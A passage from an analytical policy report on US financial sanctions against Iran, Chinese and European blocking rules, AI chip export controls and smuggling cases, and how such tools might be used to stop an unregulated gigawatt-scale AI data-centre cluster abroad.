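At first, few governments seemed frightened. China rejected the sanctions as illegal, and Russia and Pakistan said they were not bound by them. India did not say what it would do, although Washington had listed four Indian firms. Two weeks into the campaign, the United States had done nothing in response to the open defiance, according to a second overview published by Mondaq (2026).

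The UAE had promised to cut its trade and financial links with Iran a few days before the campaign began. But Roy and Sykes (2026) reported in *World mostly shrugs off Bessent’s ‘D-Day’ Iran sanctions threat* that an Abu Dhabi branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, was still open for business at the end of the first week. Turkish officials had received no formal guidance. These are early reactions, and some governments may have been more accommodating in private.

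### The $14.7 billion estimate

On 23 November FinCEN published an analysis of Iranian "shadow banking", its term for the exchange houses and front companies that move money for sanctioned Iranian customers. FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion in potentially linked activity from January 2025 to August 2026. According to L'Identità, the analysis used 4,983 suspicious activity reports, which American financial institutions file about customers or transactions they find suspicious. The institutions filed these reports before Operation Economic Outcast began, so the $14.7 billion total does not measure the campaign's effect.

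The three largest routes all ended in the UAE. Banks in China sent about $2.6 billion, banks in Singapore $981 million and banks in the United Kingdom $922 million, according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities* (2026). Together these routes made up about 31 per cent of the total. A bank "in China" may be the local branch of a foreign bank. A suspicious activity report also does not prove that a payment was illegal, according to Minfin's *$14,7 млрд через тіньові фінансові мережі* (2026).

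FinCEN saw signs that volume may have fallen, which it thought might be because the networks were partly disrupted. Its previous analysis, *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025), covered 2024. *FinCEN Releases Data Showing $9 Billion In Iranian Shadow Banking Activity* (Oaks, 2025) reports that FinCEN kept only transactions of at least $500,000 and dropped those it could not link to Iran, leaving 2,027 transactions worth $9 billion. That averages $750 million a month, compared with $735 million in the new analysis. Minfin warns against comparing the totals directly because the periods differ in length. Even the monthly averages may mislead if FinCEN changed its method.

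Late reports could make the flow appear to fall when it hasn't. American institutions were still reporting 2024 transactions in July 2025, according to Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* (2025). Suppose $800 million flowed every month from January 2025 to August 2026, but institutions had reported only half of the last four months' transactions when FinCEN collected its data. FinCEN would count $14.4 billion instead of $16 billion, and the flow would seem to have halved in May 2026.

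Iran could also have shifted its business to payments that go unreported. An American bank sees a dollar payment that passes through New York, but usually not a yuan payment between two accounts in China. If Iranian companies switched $200 million a month from dollars to yuan, the reported volume would fall by that amount even if trade did not change. Splitting payments would have had a similar effect on the 2024 data, since a $600,000 payment made as two of $300,000 would fall below the threshold.

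The Treasury seems to have recognised that other currencies matter. On the day it released the analysis, it sanctioned an Iranian exchange centre that matches exporters with importers and handles yuan and roubles. The Treasury claims the centre facilitates tens of billions of dollars in trade a year (cited in Klein, 2026, *‘Iran’s Leaders Are Panicking’*).

### Banks or the navy?

A US naval blockade of Iran's ports makes it hard to isolate the effect of the financial measures. The blockade had cut off Iran's oil exports by the end of August, Roy and Sykes reported, and the Treasury claimed in November that Iran had not loaded oil onto ships since the campaign began. If Iran is not selling oil, its bankers have less new money to move. A sharp fall in payments through Dubai could therefore result from banks' fear of sanctions, lost oil sales or both.

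Trade by land is a better test, because the navy cannot stop it. Roy and Sykes reported that Pakistan's overland trade with Iran in goods such as rice and mangoes showed no sign of slowing in the first week. A week is too short to judge the campaign, but a later fall in this trade would be stronger evidence than a fall in oil payments.

The Treasury also says some intermediaries have kept billions of dollars owed to Iran for earlier oil sales. Sanctions may have made this theft easier, since Iran would struggle to recover the money in a foreign court. But a country at war is also easier to steal from, so the losses are only weak evidence that financial pressure worked.

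### Is any bank too large to cut off?

National Law Review's list of the campaign's actions up to early October includes no Chinese bank, and Legal 500's 6 November overview, *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026), mentions none. When the Treasury sent its warning letters to two Chinese banks in April, Bessent said it would impose secondary sanctions if it could prove that Iranian money was flowing through their accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026).

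When reporters asked Treasury Secretary Bessent in August why he was not imposing secondary sanctions immediately, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" Mueller (2026), in *Bessent expands threat of secondary sanctions on Iran*, quotes him as adding that the administration was giving everyone a chance to change their behaviour. He was defending a delay, not promising to spare large banks. Asked about Chinese banks at the same event, he said that "no one is above the reach of US sanctions". Still, a bank may reasonably conclude from his remark about the financial system that he would hesitate to impose them.

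The argument that some banks are too large to sanction is based on the harm to third parties. The first Mondaq analysis notes that an SDN listing can cut depositors off from their money, disrupt innocent businesses and force a government to step in. It adds that most of the banks OFAC has listed in recent years had already lost their ties to the wider economy.

ICBC, China's largest bank, had assets of about $6.7 trillion at the end of 2024, roughly 10,000 times those of Golden Global. If OFAC listed ICBC, American importers could not pay suppliers who bank there, and American banks would have to freeze payments unrelated to Iran. Beijing would almost certainly retaliate. When the campaign began, Washington was also preparing for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and stopping Iranian oil sales risked pushing prices up further (Fortune, 2026).

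National importance does not make a bank untouchable, as VTB's first listing in 2022 shows. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine, Washington blocked VTB, which held almost a fifth of Russia's banking assets, and US allies took measures of their own. But Russia's banks mattered much less to the rest of the world than China's do. How far Washington will go thus depends on the political stakes, the bank's size, and how much American and allied business passes through it.

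A large bank may refuse the business even when punishment is unlikely. The invented figures below use the earlier formula, in which a bank refuses a customer when the expected loss exceeds the profit.

| Bank | Value of US access | Chance of losing it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regional bank | $5 million | 10% | $500,000 |
| Medium-sized bank | $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| Very large bank | $500 billion | 0.001% | $5 million |

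If a sanctioned customer offered each bank $1 million in profit, only the small bank would accept. The very large bank would refuse even though Washington would punish it in only one in 100,000 cases, and it would accept only if the chance fell below one in 500,000. The size limit therefore helps a cluster builder less than it seems to, because a bank that Washington is very unlikely to cut off can still turn the builder away.

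Washington also has penalties that are easier to use against a large bank. It can fine the bank and let it keep most of its dollar business, as it did with BNP Paribas. The Banque Misr proposal applies to the bank's branches in one country but not to its head office. A similar measure against a Chinese bank's Dubai branch would be less dangerous than listing the whole bank, though the difference might not matter much to Beijing.

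Leland Miller, who runs the data company China Beige Book, told Roy and Sykes that Washington could not wage meaningful economic warfare while ignoring China, which takes 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports. That is a strong reason to doubt that the campaign can force Iran to surrender. It is a weaker argument about individual banks, because China's largest lenders may avoid Iranian business without Washington having to punish them.

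### China's order to ignore American sanctions

China has tried to change that calculation. On 2 May 2026 its commerce ministry forbade anyone in China to comply with US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of buying Iranian oil. It was the first order under blocking rules China adopted in 2021. The order also binds the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026).

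If a refinery asks a global bank's Shanghai subsidiary to pay a supplier, the subsidiary may face American sanctions for agreeing and a Chinese fine for refusing. The blocking rules do not specify how large the fine can be. A company can ask the Chinese ministry for an exemption or OFAC for a licence (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026). A company may receive a Chinese exemption if it can show exceptional hardship (Fortune, 2026). This gives Beijing a way to let its largest banks protect their dollar business without formally withdrawing the order.

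China's State Council had added two regulations in April. One lets the government blacklist foreigners who promote measures it considers improper uses of foreign law, and order people in China not to carry out those measures. The other restricts the collection of information about Chinese supply chains, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). A bank or chip maker that asks a Chinese distributor where its servers will end up might therefore have to consider Chinese as well as American law.

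Private lawsuits could cost more than the ministry's fines. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million through two American correspondent banks to an oil supplier in Hong Kong, but the payments never arrived. OFAC put the supplier on the SDN List seven months later, and in May 2024 the banks told Haiyue that the money had gone to OFAC or was frozen on OFAC's instructions.

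Haiyue is not itself under sanctions. In February and March 2026 it sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the $40 million plus interest. Both courts accepted the cases, which Morrison Foerster describes as pending. If Haiyue wins, the subsidiaries may have to pay Haiyue in China while the original money stays frozen in the United States.

The risk of a lawsuit raises the cost of refusing a customer. In an earlier example, a global bank with US access worth $20 billion would turn down a $1 million profit if the risk of losing that access exceeded one in 20,000. If refusal would also cost it $40 million in a Chinese court, the break-even risk rises to about one in 500, so the bank would keep the customer at a risk of one in 1,000.

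But Beijing limited its order to five named refineries. The order did not tell Chinese banks to ignore American sanctions in general, and it does not protect a foreign data-centre builder. To benefit from a similar order, the builder would probably need a Chinese supplier that Beijing wanted to defend. The American sanctions had already made it harder for the refineries to obtain crude oil and forced them to sell products under other names, according to L'Orient Today.

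### Europe supports the campaign and forbids compliance

The EU publicly welcomed Operation Economic Outcast at a G20 finance ministers' meeting around the start of September, but its blocking statute prohibits European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Iran. The second Mondaq overview describes the problem this creates for a company that wants to drop an Iranian customer.

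In 2018 a German telecommunications company ended its contracts with Bank Melli after Washington restored sanctions on the bank. The European Court of Justice later held that a company generally does not have to explain why it ends a contract. But if the customer sues under the EU blocking statute, the company may have to prove that it had a reason other than American sanctions. It can also ask for permission to comply with the sanctions if continuing the contract would seriously harm it.

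A European bank can give several reasons for closing an account, such as low profits or the cost of checking payments. The statute makes refusal slower and riskier, but it rarely gives the customer a reliable way to keep a bank. It offers even less protection when European governments support the sanctions. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the statute, also endorsed the campaign. In September it tightened its licensing policy towards sanctioned Iranian banks operating in the country, according to Legal 500.

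### Reusing the Russia order against Cuba

The Iran campaign drew on sanctions laws built up over decades, but Washington can also write new ones quickly. On 29 January 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over Cuba. On 1 May he signed Executive Order 14404, which threatened foreign banks that carried out significant transactions for people sanctioned under it. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that the order closely copied the main Russia order of April 2021, including the bank provision that President Biden added in December 2023.

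The Russia programme took 32 months to go from its first order to an explicit threat against foreign banks. For Cuba, the threat came about three months after Washington declared an emergency. Washington then listed 55 people and organisations under the new order. One was GAESA, the military conglomerate thought to control most of the Cuban economy. It was already under US sanctions, so the new listing mainly increased the risk for foreigners who deal with it.

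A president who wanted to stop an unregulated AI cluster could declare a new emergency and reuse the same text, changing only the people and economic sectors it covered. The drafting might take weeks, while a large site and its power supply take years to build, so the president could threaten sanctions well before the final payments were made.

The Cuba order also tests how well secondary sanctions work when American allies are the suppliers. Euro-area countries sold Cuba an average of $463 million a year in sensitive goods from 2021 to 2025, compared with $290 million from China. CSIS found that fewer than 1 per cent of US listings related to Cuba also appear on EU or British lists. European companies could take payment in euros, and the EU could amend its blocking statute to forbid them to comply with the new order. CSIS still expects individual firms to decide their Cuban business is too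 small to justify risking access to dollars.

Stopping one group of suppliers may not stop the trade, however. CSIS notes that Turkish exports of sensitive goods to Russia fell in 2023 and 2024 as Washington added names to its sanctions lists, while exports from India rose. Russia's total imports of these goods largely recovered within a year of the invasion, mainly because China and Hong Kong replaced Western suppliers. A cluster builder could also switch suppliers for goods that several countries make, such as transformers and cables, but would find this much harder for the most advanced AI chips.

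## AI chip sales: export controls, banks and the smuggling cases

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. US export controls apply to these chips in every country, whatever currency the buyer uses. A bank that knowingly finances an illegal chip sale can therefore break US law even if it pays in yuan and nobody involved is American.

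### How American law follows a chip

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, claims authority over anything located in the United States, American-made goods anywhere, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also claims authority over foreign goods whose makers used certain American software, technology or tools. TSMC makes its advanced chips with American equipment, so a powerful enough AI chip falls under the rule even if it goes straight from Taiwan to the buyer.

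In October 2023 BIS applied a version of the rule to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, then needed a US licence to deliver chips to the designers or their subsidiaries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the country, the buyer and the use. If the Taipei server maker sells $100 million of Nvidia servers to a local company in Paraguay, the sale will generally not need one. If the Paraguayan company later resells the servers to a company in Shenzhen, it needs a licence from the US government, even though neither company is American and the servers may never have been in the United States.

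The regulations also bind people who never handle the servers, because General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to finance or otherwise service goods under US export controls if they know that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. Lawyers from Winston & Strawn note in The Banking Law Journal (2025) that the prohibition can apply to foreigners acting abroad, regardless of currency.

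Bank A in China breaks US law if it makes the Paraguayan company's payment for the servers after one of its loan officers has read a contract to deliver them to Shenzhen without a license. OFAC could fine TransTel and Adani only because their payments passed through an American bank. BIS can penalize Bank A even if no American bank is involved, because the chips are subject to US export controls and Bank A knew about the unlicensed delivery.

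### What BIS expects of banks

In October 2024 BIS explained how banks should comply with export controls. According to its *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024), "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Investigators can infer that awareness from a bank's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts, such as not questioning a customer it suspects of smuggling.

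BIS recommends checks at three points:

1. Before accepting a customer, and regularly afterwards, the bank compares its name with BIS's lists of restricted companies. It also checks a list of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia. If it finds a match and the customer exports controlled goods, the bank should ask the customer to certify that it has adequate controls.
2. After making payments, the bank looks for warning signs. These include a customer that refuses to identify the end user, an address it shares with a blacklisted company, and a last-minute change that moves the payment away from a country of concern.
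3. While processing a cross-border payment that is likely to involve exports, the bank checks the names against a much shorter set of lists, covering the most serious export offenders, military-intelligence users and some companies on the Entity List. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence for goods under US export controls.

BIS does not expect banks to investigate every payment before making it, because they usually see only a few names and an amount. But a warning sign that turns up after the first payment can give the bank knowledge about the next one. The bank could therefore stop handling a builder's payments after the second of forty instalments, even though it did nothing wrong in making the first.

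After a bank files a suspicious activity report, BIS may also give it enough information to know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS then expects the bank to stop servicing the goods and, if necessary, drop the customer. This looks like a useful way to stop the remaining payments for a cluster, at least where the goods are illegal and the bank cares about American law.

The guidance covers US and foreign banks. US banks have an extra duty not to support certain weapons and military-intelligence programmes, even where the goods fall outside US export controls.

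Being on the Entity List is much less severe for a bank customer than being on OFAC's SDN List. BIS states that its restrictions do not by themselves prevent a company from receiving banking services, so a company on the Entity List can keep a dollar account and pay its staff from it.

### Has a bank ever paid a penalty?

When BIS issued the guidance, no penalty against a financial institution under General Prohibition Ten had become public, according to Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime*. The chip prosecutions since then have targeted sellers, brokers and buyers. Banks can be legally liable, but BIS does not seem to have tested that liability in a known case.

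That is partly because knowledge is hard to prove. A bank that moves a customer's money rarely sees a technical description of the goods, and might not understand one. Alberto Almaraz, a trade compliance specialist, told Global Trade Review that "bankers are not engineers". He thought some banks might drop customers or leave risky countries. The Winston & Strawn lawyers add that BIS has limited resources and probably prefers to pursue exporters. If it acts against a bank, they expect the target to be a foreign bank that keeps processing questionable payments.

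The penalty is also smaller than the one OFAC can threaten. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to $364,992 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the $100 million server payment, the maximum is $200 million. If the bank would earn $1 million from the customer, it breaks even at a one in 200 chance of being fined that amount. The global bank in the earlier example had US access worth $20 billion to lose and broke even at one in 20,000. Criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison, would make the managers more cautious than the fine alone would.

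Lenders can ask more about the goods than payment banks can, because they negotiate a contract and can insist on seeing documents. In November 2026 Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). Bridge had supplied Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips. A clause like this can give a bank the right to stop lending over a suspected violation without waiting for BIS to prove one.

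### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. The men were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* contains the main allegations.

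A Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for many of the servers to go on to customers in China without a licence, and that false records hid this from Super Micro's compliance staff. At least $510 million of servers, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

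The Justice Department did not explain where Company-1, the purchaser, got $2.5 billion. Some of the money presumably came from the customers in China. Company-1 accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned over the period, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

The department also did not explain how the case began. It described an audit by Super Micro in August 2025 and a later inspection by the Commerce Department, and alleged that the defendants tried to mislead the auditors and inspectors. It did not mention bank records. It charged the men with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, but not with bank fraud or money laundering.

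Super Micro is based in San Jose, so American banks probably received much of the money. They would have seen a company in Southeast Asia paying an American manufacturer for computers, which is ordinary business. Unless the payment records showed that the servers were going to China, the banks had little reason to stop the payments.

Super Micro was not indicted and said it was cooperating, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). A consultant to the company has since pleaded guilty, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*. Liaw denies the charges. In August Taiwan indicted nine people in a related case, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). Foreign prosecutions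 can add to US ones when the government where the servers are made or stored also wants to stop the trade.

### A smaller case with a money trail

Prosecutors in an earlier Florida case made more use of payments. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against two US citizens and two Chinese nationals, all living in the United States, for conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China (Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

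Prosecutors alleged that a Tampa company controlled by two of the defendants bought the chips through an Alabama electronics business. About 400 older Nvidia chips reached China, and agents stopped two later shipments of newer ones. The defendants allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to fund the scheme. The charges included money laundering, so those transfers were part of the alleged crime.

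The announcement does not explain what first drew the investigators' attention. The bank records help identify who paid, a detail missing from the public account of the much larger Super Micro case. The records seem to have been more useful for proving the case than for preventing the first exports.

Bank reports can also start investigations. After BIS and FinCEN asked banks to watch for illegal exports to Russia, banks had filed 333 reports covering nearly $1 billion of suspicious activity by September 2023, according to Blank Rome's *Export Controls Are a New National Security Focus*. The average report covered about $3 million, close to the size of the transfers in the Florida case.

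### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department started investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring for diverted chips. It asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). US officials inspected Megaspeed in person in 2025 and then opened a criminal investigation. The company says its business is lawful.

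On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List with six other companies in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

| Case | Buyer | Source of the money | Known origin of the case | Bank records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
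| Super Micro | Company-1, Southeast Asia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None cited in the announcement |
| Florida | A Tampa company | Partly transfers from China | Not disclosed | $3.89m in transfers |
| Megaspeed | Megaspeed, Singapore | Not disclosed | Commerce's monitoring of chip sales | None cited; officials sought Nvidia's sales records |

These are only three cases, and investigators do not reveal all their evidence. But they could use Nvidia's records and a site inspection to learn where Megaspeed's chips were supposed to be, which they could not learn from a list of payments.

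### What Washington allows

The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips sold to China since October 2022, but it has changed how it treats applications several times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let selected Chinese customers buy the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind its best, subject to a 25 per cent duty (Tom's Hardware, *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*). The following month BIS stopped presuming that it would reject such applications and began judging each one separately (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

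Under one condition of the new policy, a product's total shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register notice. The buyer must also prevent unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million requested. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to AP's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

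Approval did not guarantee a sale. Nvidia described its shipments under the programme as limited and said in November that they had stopped. But once BIS had licensed a purchase, a bank could finance it without breaking General Prohibition Ten. A year earlier, the bank could have committed an offence by knowingly financing the same purchase.

In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules again by restricting chip rentals. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been using them remotely in data centres in Southeast Asia. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

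That performance measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, close to TechCrunch's estimate of 750, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A large training cluster has tens of thousands of such chips, so even a small part of one could exceed the limit.

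The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted customer. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

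The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (1 December 2026), most sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence.

| Buyer and site | US licence for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Any company, site in China, Russia or Iran | Yes |
| Chinese-owned company, site in any country | Yes |
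| Local company in one of the five newly added countries | Yes, since November 2026 |
| American-owned company in one of those five countries | Generally no, but with monthly reports |
| Site anywhere that provides computing to Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes, if the supplier knows |
| Company on the Entity List, site in any country | Yes |
| Unlisted local company in Paraguay with local customers | Generally no |

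The last row matters most for a cluster outside regulation, because a country's lack of AI rules is not in itself a reason to require a licence, so a seller might lawfully supply the whole site.

### How much depends on politics

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed more than two years after opening its investigation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had acted late. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

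BIS announced the remote-access rule soon after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the listing. The announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS (2026)). Five days later, Bessent said older chips for China needed no further restrictions.

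The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this support seems to imply BIS did not already have that authority. BIS now argues that its rules have prohibited much of this business since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a court rejected the new limits on remote access, BIS could still require licences for the chips themselves.

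Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, but it is unclear what policy might follow, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

### Has OFAC sanctioned anyone over AI chips?

The US government has mainly used export licences, the Entity List and criminal charges to control the trade in AI chips. OFAC does not appear to have sanctioned anyone solely for trading in them.

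In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, had exported more than 1,000 advanced Dell servers with Nvidia or AMD processors to Russia. Days later OFAC put the company on the SDN List for supplying technology to Russia. OFAC acted under its Russia programme, so the case does not show that it could have listed the company for selling the same servers to an ordinary customer in a country not under US sanctions.

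Existing programmes could still cover some clusters. For example, if the operator used the site for serious cyberattacks on the United States, OFAC could list the operator under the sanctions programme for malicious cyber activity. That programme also covers people who give material support to a listed operator, so suppliers could be listed too. But OFAC would need evidence of attacks or a similar offence, beyond the fact that the operator had built an unusually large computer.

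### What a new order would need to say

The President would probably need a new executive order to threaten the suppliers of a lawful but unregulated cluster. His emergency declaration would have to identify an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. It could cite the danger that an uninspected site might train systems capable of major cyberattacks or of helping to make weapons.

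The order would then have to define the site. A limit on electricity use would be easy to measure but would also cover large American-owned data centres in friendly countries. A better definition might cover any site above, say, 1.5 billion units of total processing performance (about 95,000 H100s) whose operator refuses inspection or whose host government does not enforce agreed rules. The order could let the Treasury name individual sites, so suppliers would not have to measure them.

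To reach suppliers, the order would need to authorise sanctions on anyone who provides significant goods, services or finance to a named site. It should list the goods it covers, such as AI servers, large transformers, turbines and cooling equipment. Without a list, a company selling cement or catering might stop work too. That could help isolate the site, but it would make the order harder for allies to accept.

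The drafters could copy the bank provisions of the Russia order of December 2023 or the Cuba order that followed it. The new order should apply in any currency and specify whether the bank must have known about the site. If, like the Russia order, it did not require such knowledge, banks would probably reject many payments for ordinary data centres too.

The order would also need to give companies time to end existing contracts. Otherwise, a turbine maker that had already been paid half the price might have to choose between American sanctions and a lawsuit from the buyer. Thirty days might be enough for a bank, but a contractor could need longer to leave a half-finished power plant safely.

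The emergency powers act has an exception for information and informational materials, which an operator might invoke to protect imports of research papers or perhaps some software. The exception would give little help to a supplier of chips or electrical transformers.

For the chips alone, BIS could act without an emergency declaration. It could put the builder on the Entity List, which would also cover American-made power equipment, or notify particular suppliers that they need a licence. According to The Vanguard USA's account of the November rule, BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or further listings.

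### Refusing the chip or refusing the payment

For the most advanced chips, refusing the goods is the stronger measure, because the buyer has few other places to go. If Nvidia refuses to sell, the builder can try AMD, a reseller or a less advanced chip. If one bank refuses a payment, there are thousands of others. Suppose nine banks in ten would turn the builder down and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one of 20 banks accepts is

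1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 88 per cent

Real banks often follow one another's decisions, so the chance is probably lower than this. But the builder needs only one willing bank at each end, and can use the same banks for later instalments.

Resellers weaken control over the chips in a similar way. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, at least $510 million of servers got past both the manufacturer's checks and the government's licensing rules in a few weeks. A builder willing to break the law might acquire many chips through several such resellers. But it would have no reliable source of repairs, because Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems. It would also have to hide a very large site from people looking for missing servers.

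The two measures also hurt different parties, depending on whether delivery or payment comes first. If the builder has received all its servers but still owes $60 million of the $100 million price, a frozen payment mainly hurts the seller. If the builder has paid in full before delivery, the seller's refusal to ship leaves the builder with no servers and a claim for a refund. A seller that fears sanctions will therefore want to be paid early, while a buyer that fears losing its licence will want the servers before it pays.

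General Prohibition Ten connects the two measures by making it illegal to finance an unlawful chip sale. It doesn't give banks a reason to refuse a lawful sale, so it restricts payments only as far as licensing policy restricts sales. A bank breaks the rule only if it knows about the violation, and it usually knows less about the goods than the seller does.

However, sanctions on payments can cover much more of the site. A German turbine or a Chinese transformer may contain too little controlled American content for BIS to require a licence. If the builder buys one in euros or yuan, Washington's main remaining options are to threaten the manufacturer or its bank with sanctions.

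## The contracts for a one-gigawatt cluster, tested one by one

A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses nearly as much power as one of Akkuyu's reactors will produce. Its builder needs contracts for chips, servers, power equipment, cooling and construction, and losing any one of them can make the others useless. Some suppliers could not survive without the United States and others barely trade with it, so a threat that stops one contract may not affect another.

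### What a gigawatt costs

Young Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese server maker Foxconn, puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The estimate assumes Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. The site would hold 3,557 server racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion of computing hardware, which leaves $14.6 billion for everything else.

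The research firm Bernstein estimated in November 2025 that a gigawatt of data center capacity cost $35 billion with the previous generation of Nvidia chips, Blackwell, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives $44 billion. Nvidia's own figure implies the highest total. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company told investors that its possible revenue per gigawatt had grown from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin, excluding the cost of the building.

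| Estimate | Computing hardware | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Blackwell | $20bn | $15bn | $35bn |
| Epoch AI | $30bn | $14bn | $44bn |
| Foxconn, Vera Rubin | $32bn | $15bn | $47bn |
| Nvidia's revenue figure plus $15bn for the site | $40bn | $15bn | $55bn |

The estimates are close for the site but differ for the computers, partly because they assume different chip generations. Nvidia's $40 billion figure also assumes a customer who buys nearly everything Nvidia sells. The estimates measure a gigawatt differently too. Epoch AI counts only the power that reaches the servers; in its separate model of yearly costs, cooling and other losses add about 14 per cent.

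Bernstein gives the most detailed split. The amounts below apply its percentages to its $35 billion total.

| Part of the site | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 39% | $13.7bn |
| Networking | 13% | $4.6bn |
| Other processors and storage | about 4% | $1.5bn |
| Generators and turbines | 6% | $2.1bn |
| Transformers | 5% | $1.8bn |
| Backup power supplies | 4% | $1.4bn |
| Cooling | 4% | $1.4bn |
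| Other equipment, buildings, land and labour | about 25% | $8.7bn |

The transformers cost about an eighth as much as the AI chips, but without them the site has no power. If the local grid cannot supply a gigawatt, the builder also needs a power station, which would cost far more than the $2.1 billion listed in the table for generators and turbines.

### Who sells these things, and what they could lose

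| Contract | Main suppliers | Usual currency | What losing the US would cost them | Supplier with little US business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and networking | Nvidia, AMD | Dollars | They are American and must obey any ban | Huawei |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | Mostly dollars | Most of its revenue, and American tools | SMIC, with older technology |
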